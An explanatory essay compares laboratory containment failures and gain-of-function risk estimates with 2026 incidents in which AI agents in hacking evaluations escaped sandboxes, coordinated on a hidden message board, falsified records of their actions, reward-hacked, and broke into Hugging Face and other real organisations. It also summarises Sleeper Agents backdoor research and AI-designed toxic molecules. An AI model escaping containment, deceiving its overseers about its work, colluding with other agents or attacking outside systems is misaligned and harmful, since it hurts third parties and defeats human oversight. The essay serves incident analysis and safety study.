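The weak point in the laboratories' containment was the drains. Inspectors found no fault in the air filters or other major safety features. Merial disinfected its waste chemically, but probably not well enough to kill all the virus in such large volumes. The waste then ran through old pipes to a shared treatment plant. Those pipes were therefore part of the containment, and they leaked. People at the site had worried about the pipes for years, but the two organisations and the government department responsible had not found the money to replace them.

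Spratt thought the virus had probably seeped into the ground and that contractors' vehicles had carried it to the first farm, although nobody had direct evidence. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, also judged a leak from the drains likely, according to VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007). The disease reached eight farms. The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* reports a second accidental leak that November.

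Merial's site director knew that live virus probably entered the pipes, but the institute's safety officer apparently did not. The department that licensed and inspected the institute also paid for about 65% of its work. Spratt recommended an independent inspector, partly because this arrangement could look like a conflict of interest.

### Making bird flu spread between ferrets

Laboratories grade containment from biosafety level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to level 4, for the most dangerous. At level 3, staff usually work at open-fronted cabinets that draw air inwards. Stricter laboratories use airtight boxes with built-in gloves. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, counted 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide and estimated several thousand at level 3.

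The laboratories at Birmingham and Pirbright grew existing viruses, but around 2011 two teams altered one. They worked with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains, the researchers wanted to find genetic changes that help the virus spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. They created viruses not found in nature that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people.

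The ferret studies started a long dispute about such gain-of-function research. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. The US government paused new funding for certain experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017.

### An estimate of deaths per laboratory-year

During the second pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of creating a deadly flu virus that spreads easily. Their calculation multiplies five factors:

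Expected deaths per laboratory-year = a × s × N × r × c

Here a is the chance that a worker catches the virus during a year of work in one laboratory, and s is the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. N is the world's population, r is the share of people who catch the virus, and c is the share of those who die.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| a: a worker is infected | 0.2% | 0.2% |
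| s: the virus spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| N: world population | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| r: share of people infected | 24% | 38% |
| c: share of the infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the range as 2,000 to 1.4 million. They also put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, which looks like a mistake, since multiplying their factors gives about 17 million.

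The 0.2% figure comes from four infections at American level 3 laboratories in 2,044 laboratory-years. Records from laboratories run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker each year. The estimate based on this second rate was between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

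An expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year represents a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a pandemic that kills millions, not 2,000 actual deaths every year. Decades without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence against the estimate.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could overstate or understate the risk. Most such work takes place under stricter conditions than ordinary level 3, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But some countries have weaker standards than the United States, and the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels.

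### Fouchier's answer

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied to the estimate factor by factor in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that it ignored the precautions there, where staff used airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals and were vaccinated against the strain they studied. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed almost every step of his argument in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

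| Fouchier's step | Effect on the risk | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years | Starts below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year | Many people with access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | Divides by 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | Multiplies by 0.35 | The original infection rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
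| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Multiplies by 0.2 | The original rate also includes prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | Divides by 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | Divides by 100 | Nobody noticed some past infections in time |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | Divides by 2 | The experiments were meant to reveal which viruses could cause a pandemic |

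Fouchier concluded that ten workers would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. He also thought the assumed death rate was far too high, because doctors miss mild cases of H5N1, but he did not estimate how far off it was.

Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an outbreak per worker-year is about 2 billion times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby derived from the NIAID records. The choice of records accounts for a factor of 700, and the adjustments in the table account for the remaining factor of about 3 million.

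The absence of viral infections over 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate only slightly below the original 0.2%. If the true rate is R per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in that time is about e^(−2,044R), which falls to 5% only when R reaches 3/2,044, or about 0.15%.

Fouchier's largest adjustments also depend on the same people noticing an accident in the same building. As with the backup engines and computers discussed earlier, multiplying the factors gives the wrong result if one event can defeat several precautions together. Shortly before the exchange, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent out anthrax and Ebola samples that they wrongly believed were harmless, and a flu sample that they did not know contained a more dangerous strain. The laboratories that received the samples had no reason to use special cabinets, vaccines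 or quarantine.

Suppose that just one infection in a thousand follows a mix-up of this kind, and that none of the precautions applies in those cases. Even with Fouchier's starting rate of 1 in 70,000, an outbreak becomes roughly 2,800 times more likely than Fouchier calculated. Ten workers would then start one every 12 million to 140 million years, or every 17,000 to 200,000 years with the NIAID rate. The odds of a mix-up are invented, but the example shows how little the precautions inside a laboratory can matter once the virus has left it.

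Fouchier's criticism of the original estimate is still reasonable. The estimate applied an average infection rate to an unusually careful laboratory, and past laboratory infections have rarely spread. According to Merler and colleagues, American laboratories reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, and none led to another case. But none of the 11 involved a virus, so they are poor evidence about a virus that researchers have selected for its ability to spread.

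### What the research might be worth

If ferret-adapted viruses are harmless to people, as some argue they may be, the research carries less risk but also has less benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that if only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three quarters, but three out of four warnings based on the mutations would be mistaken.

Health officials were already using the results. The CDC had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the mutations in H5N1 samples there. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that the results were being used but saw no evidence that this had improved any decision. The 2009 flu virus caused a pandemic although it lacked one of the mutations on the watch list.

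Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, an annual chance of about 3.3%. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories would add between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points to that annual chance. If natural and laboratory pandemics were equally deadly, the research would have to prevent between 3% and 36% of the harm from natural ones to offset its own risk, though by Fouchier's figures almost any benefit would be enough.

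Even if the benefits of the experiments outweigh the risks, they might not be justified if safer work could achieve the same thing. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) bases this argument on the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical research that allows experiments that endanger life only if the benefits justify the risk and researchers cannot obtain them more safely. Money for ferret studies could instead pay for better vaccines or disease surveillance. This argument is stronger than the casualty estimate because it does not require knowing the risk precisely. It does require judging what other research can find out, and defenders of the ferret studies believed that only an experiment could prove that H5N1 was able to spread between mammals.

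### The American ban

On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An existing policy on such work was due to take effect the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy.

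The replacement came more than ten months late. The United States Government (2026) dated its new policy 20 July, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced it eight days later. The policy bars federal money for research that could seriously harm society and is likely enough to produce any of seven results. These results include making a microbe more harmful, helping it spread or resist vaccines and drugs, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

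In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and reads it as covering the ferret experiments. Other cases are less clear, because the policy replaces a list of dangerous microbes with a judgement about consequences. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules but told reporters that the new ones could be too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected them to discourage all research on infectious disease. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

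The suspensions continue until the review body is in place and funding agencies have issued their own guidance, which the policy gives them 180 days to do. Stopping privately funded research would require a new law.

A ban on enhancing microbes would not have addressed the faults at Birmingham or Pirbright, where the trouble came from growing large amounts of existing viruses. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a separate proposal from August, is closer to that problem. Its draft biosafety policy would cover all biological hazards, while the current guidelines cover genetically modified material.

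### Chemical designs and AI models

The American policy prohibits purely computational research on biological agents only if it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it is much easier to copy than a virus.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration at a small American company whose software proposed new medicines. The software normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 designs that met their threshold, including some known chemical weapons.

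Nobody made any of the molecules, so the new ones were only predicted to be dangerous. The software was also far more limited than current AI, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. But it showed that a model trained to recognise harm can also help people look for it. The researchers admitted they had been naive about this.

AI researchers sometimes deliberately train models to behave badly, a practice Shevlane and colleagues compared to gain-of-function work. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and one form of that training taught some models to hide the behavior better. Planting a fault makes a repair much easier to judge, because researchers know exactly what it should remove.

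Other researchers make a model dangerous in order to find out what outsiders could do with it. Before OpenAI released its downloadable model gpt-oss, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that this version was still weaker than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered and had rated below its high-risk threshold. Making the dangerous version seems justified, because other people could have done the same after the release, when OpenAI could no longer withdraw the files.

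Unlike a flu virus, a stolen model does not spread by itself, since someone needs computers to run it. But a thief can copy a model perfectly and leave the original in place, so its owners may not notice the theft. The theft of a small model with a planted fault is much less dangerous than the theft of a leading model trained to attack computer systems.

### Tests that become training data

Even if a dangerous model stays contained, text from its tests can spread. Publishing the questions and methods lets other researchers check the results, but it also helps people who want to bring out the same dangerous ability. Developers may then collect the published text, along with much of the internet, to train their next model.

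If a model's training text includes the answers to a safety test, the model may pass from memory, which creates false assurance. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, memorised answers instead make a model look more dangerous than it is. Test authors often put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. This fails if developers do not filter for the string, or if someone reposts the questions without it.

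Transcripts of models behaving badly could also serve as examples for later models to imitate. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a broader version of this idea by training fairly small models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

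The researchers deliberately added many of these documents, so a few published transcripts would probably matter much less. The experiment also suggests developers could offset some of the harm by adding better examples, without keeping every transcript secret.

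## How an OpenAI evaluation reached Hugging Face's systems

The evaluation that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had been described by its creators in a paper on 11 May, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Agents taking the test in July read the paper and drew a mistaken conclusion from it.

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from two documents published on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the latter with a staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so several important figures are supported only by OpenAI's own account.

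### The test and its barriers

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program and a specified flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. METR estimated that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. That share does not show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because neither company has published how many agents were running on each model.

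As in many such evaluations, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. It also replaced its products' detailed standing instructions with short, generic ones.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal server that kept copies of public software packages. The server was partly a containment measure, because the sandboxes did not have to contact the internet themselves. But all the agents shared it, and it could reach the internet, so like the drains at Pirbright, it could undermine the containment it was part of.

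### Warnings from May to July

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training gets a spreadsheet task that depends on web pages it cannot open. It tries to reach the internet anyway, and fails |
| 12 May | Another agent in training leaves a request for a missing file on the package server. Others find such notes, and a message board develops |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team notices the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
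| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the package server |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from the agents knocks out the server |
| 5 July | Staff discover the agents' administrator access and take the server offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online |
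| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks like the clearest missed opportunity. The staff on call knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a shared server and using it to move around the network. OpenAI does not explain the decision, but concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI's response during the pause in early July was too narrow. Engineers closed the route that the agents had used, and OpenAI told the server's developer about the flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. They had treated the problem as a faulty server, although the agents' behaviour was just as unexpected. INSAG criticised the Chernobyl crew for continuing without finding out why the reactor was behaving unexpectedly.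 OpenAI did stop, but it restarted before it had found out why its agents had behaved as they did.

### The break-in and its discovery

Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC). OpenAI's researchers were launching tens of thousands of them, some with enough computing budget to run for days. That evening, one agent started a new message board after concluding that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

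Early on 11 July, agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's systems, and that afternoon they started running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several groups of servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. A large share stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

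Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a weekend of automated activity. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

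Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI therefore realised only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that its agents were probably responsible. It made the connection largely because other agents had since attacked OpenAI.

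The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some private data. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents also entered four accounts on other online services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

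Neither company has reported any injuries, but OpenAI shut down the research model and the models derived from it, and rebuilt parts of its infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also delayed its next public model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, and that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena.

### What the agents were looking for

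In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had broken in to obtain the test's answers. METR's investigators explained the break-in differently. They found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and the ExploitGym paper describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them.

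OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without accessing Hugging Face's systems.

Instead, hundreds of the agents tried to make the cheat look legitimate. Some tried to modify the target programs, while others tried to find out how the scorer worked or to alter the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain falsified entries, although all the falsified entries it found were small, obvious tests. This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier attempts at the evaluation.

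METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI model labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier records as the main reason for about 30. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

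In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it considered this manipulative. Such restraint was rare. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and the agent did not try to do so in any of them.

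### Limits of the outside investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period the team could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

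The investigators first received about 80 transcripts. OpenAI later gave them many more, and the investigators estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Most transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often accepted an agent's own view of its actions. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

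They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers. This ruled out the most direct way to identify a cause, which would be to change one condition and run the same model again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search a model's training data, and that METR also favours experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

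### Tasks that nobody had solved

According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 there.

According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved. If the estimate also holds for OpenAI's version, models must have found correct flags for at least 70 of these tasks, presumably by some other route. The number would be higher if some of the unsolved tasks were merely very hard. OpenAI did not check which route the models used, so its scores may have overstated the ability that the test was supposed to measure.

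The 93% figure is strong evidence that unsolved tasks played a part, but it does not show whether this was because the tasks were impossible or because the agents spent longer on them. An agent with an easy task finishes early and has less time to explore its surroundings. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had done more reasoning. Running the same model on solvable tasks for the same amount of time would help separate the two explanations.

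The earlier incidents suggest that impossible tasks matter. The agents in the 8 and 12 May incidents were not doing hacking tests. One needed web pages it could not open, and the other needed a missing file.

ExploitGym's score depended on the flag, so an agent that correctly reported its task as impossible would apparently have scored no better than one that failed. Some agents also saw no way to contact anyone. One that noticed the breach at Hugging Face considered reporting it, but reasoned that there was no user to tell. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, and found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

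If the agents had been able to report that a task was impossible, many might not have looked for another way to pass. Some might still have kept looking, because an agent rewarded only for flags would have had a reason to continue.

### Cheating that training had rewarded

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that reward hacking had become more common as training went on. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

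Agents also increasingly tried to break into parts of their environment when their normal tools did not work, and training sometimes rewarded this too. OpenAI had taught its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to leaving each other messages elsewhere. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

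The agents that started communicating again on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was active. Training therefore probably contributed to the incident, but how much is unclear because OpenAI did not compare the model with one that had never received these rewards.

Experiments elsewhere suggest the mechanism is real. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1, a much older model, on examples of fairly harmless cheating. The model then cheated more often on tasks where cheating would do more harm. The tasks were artificial and resembled one another, so the result may not carry over fully to the very different conditions inside OpenAI.

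### Missing alarms and missing instructions

OpenAI already had monitors that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had used them mainly on coding agents that helped its staff. It has since extended them to training and evaluations. The company says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

That claim is plausible, since the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June the security tool worked and staff correctly traced the problem to ExploitGym, but the run continued. By the standard Australian transport investigators use, the missing monitors count as a contributing factor only if the accident would probably not have happened had they been in place. That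 depends on how staff would have responded to an alert.

OpenAI also tested its models with the standing instructions and surrounding software used in its products, which tell a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, compared with the short instructions used in evaluations. Separately, OpenAI found that a second model that reviews risky actions in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it checked.

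A filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking ability, but an instruction to attack only the assigned target would not necessarily do so. OpenAI could probably have kept that instruction and still learned what it wanted to know. The product instructions may lower a model's score on the test, but OpenAI has not published whether they do.

If every agent had acted independently, a hundredfold drop would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might still have been enough, because a single agent found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face and others then copied it. But seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to build on.

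### How cheating spreads between agents

Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. The agents may have persuaded one another, or the board may have gathered agents that were already inclined to join. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

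Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this problem because the researchers decided which agents would see a cheat.

In the first experiment, 720 agents worked alone on problems with automatic tests. Some problems had their original tests, while others had a faulty test or two tests that contradicted each other. A quarter of the agents saw only the task. The others also saw a working cheat, presented as an anonymous piece of code, as a teammate's accepted answer, or as an accepted answer with a higher score. In another experiment, 1,224 agents worked in teams of four or sixteen for three rounds. After each round, they saw what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

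In other experiments, Vaid tried to separate a teammate's influence from that of the cheat. One presented the same kind of accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. Another varied the number of successful cheaters from zero to three. The first 14 experiments used the same model, and a later one tested whether other models behaved similarly.

Vaid presents the results as causal evidence that cheating emerges among agents and spreads between them. If so, the message board probably spread cheating as well as attracting agents that cheated. The experiments do not establish that it would spread an attack on an outside company. Vaid's agents could cheat within their assigned task, but OpenAI's agents also had to disregard the harm to someone else. OpenAI's agents never learned how OpenAI scored the test, so they had no proof that their cheat would work.

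### A badly built test or a badly behaved model

On one reading, the incident was mainly a failure of test engineering. OpenAI gave persistent agents tasks that were probably impossible, ran thousands of them around a shared server, and restarted the test after the agents had taken control of that server. The hundredfold drop supports this reading, because better instructions greatly improved the behaviour of the same models. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

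Others put more weight on the models' dispositions, meaning how they tend to behave across many situations. OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models started the message board and shared ways to cheat during training, when they were not taking a hacking test. The test cannot have caused behaviour that appeared weeks earlier in spreadsheet tasks. The agents also recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so unclear instructions cannot be the whole explanation. The research model did most of the damage, but the commercial model also took part.

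The evidence favours a combination of the two readings. A model that gave up when it ran out of permitted options would not have broken out, however badly OpenAI had designed the test. But the same models would probably have done much less harm if the tasks had been solvable or there had been no shared server. The hundredfold drop shows that the tendency depended heavily on circumstances, but not that it was absent. If a few words of instruction suppress the tendency, it may return when someone leaves them out.

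OpenAI could make its next evaluation safer with better isolation and solvable tasks, but those changes would not remove the habits that training had rewarded. Those habits could cause trouble in ordinary work, where tasks are also sometimes impossible.

The tendency to cheat, the flaws in the package server and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems all existed before the evaluation, which revealed them. A criminal with a capable model might have found Hugging Face's weaknesses anyway. But the testing did cause this break-in, because the agents would not have been running if OpenAI had not resumed its evaluations on 7 July.

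A smaller incident of this kind could have happened without ExploitGym, and to some extent one already had. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work had used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create material on the site. As at Chernobyl, the danger could arise outside the test, and some people in the organisation had seen signs of it beforehand. The break-in showed how far the agents could go, but OpenAI's on-call staff had known since 27 June that the agents were communicating and moving through its network.

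## AI evaluations left open to the internet, by mistake and by choice

OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to reach the internet. In several other evaluations in 2026, agents faced no barrier because testers had left a connection open by mistake or provided one on purpose. Some of these agents attacked real companies and people, often after reasoning that their targets were part of the exercise.

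### The NORAD false alarm

Military staff faced the opposite confusion on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles and found no sign of an attack.

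The General Accounting Office, which reviewed the warning system for Congress in 1981, attributed the alarm to test data that had accidentally entered the live system. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, warned in a now-declassified memo that such alerts were not rare and that officials were complacent about them.

NORAD's officers could recover from the error because they had satellite and radar evidence that did not pass through the faulty display. The agents in 2026 also had evidence about whether their surroundings were real, but they often explained it away.

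### A fictional company with a real address

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had entered a real organisation's systems, and these runs made up three incidents at three different organisations.

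All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had it. The filters used in the public product were off, as is usual in such tests, but the models still had their safety training. Neither company had noticed the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions.

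Anthropic had used an automated search that missed some transcripts. In August it found a seventh run, from January, which raised the number of incidents to four. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

Four of the seven runs hit the same real company. Irregular had invented a company for a scenario about a disloyal employee. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that such a name does not belong to a real business or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The models' instructions gave the simulated target's addresses inside the test network, and most runs stayed there. In a handful, the model made little progress, looked outside the network and found the real company.

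The name would have been harmless if the connection had been closed. The open connection would still have caused harm with a better name, because the other three incidents had nothing to do with the name.

### Four models and four responses

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the matching name. In its written reasoning, it called the website and the users in the database real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account.

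Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected partners, planned to publish harmful software in a public registry, where a fictional employee would install it. The model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, the correct year. It published the software, and 15 outside computers installed it before the registry removed it in under an hour. One of those computers leaked a login, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

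An unreleased research model lost its target when the test system automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model had found a connection to the internet, but after running checks it wrongly concluded that this was a sealed replica, and it broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name and deciding that the company was out of scope.

The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and meanwhile entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

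In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the newest of the three models it then knew about was the only one to stop. Its later experiments weakened that idea. When Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript from the point where the model had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as the research model, behaved worst.

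The experiments support the earlier suggestion that OpenAI's agents might have behaved better if they could have reported that a task was impossible. When Anthropic's researchers gave the research model a working way to abandon the task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### One fault, several developers

Irregular's other customers soon made similar disclosures. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's, then found and used credentials for the site.

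Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and press reports said its Muse Spark 1.1 model had altered the victim's internal systems. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also faulted Meta's own oversight and asked how the company had authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

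In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May. Willison quotes a news report in which Google said that the model had ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real.

Irregular says the later disclosures all stem from the issue that Anthropic reported first. The open connection may not have been simply a technical mistake. Anthropic called it both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), apparently describing these tests, said the sandbox had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If so, some people involved may have meant the connection to be open while others told the models it was closed.

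Irregular argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly secured that most leading models could break in. That is a fair point about ability, but after recognising that the company was real, Opus 4.7 continued, whereas Gemini, by Google's account, stopped.

Other testers checked their records too. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

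### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* says both choices were common practice in such evaluations.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents from several developers tried to break into simulated networks at AISI. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

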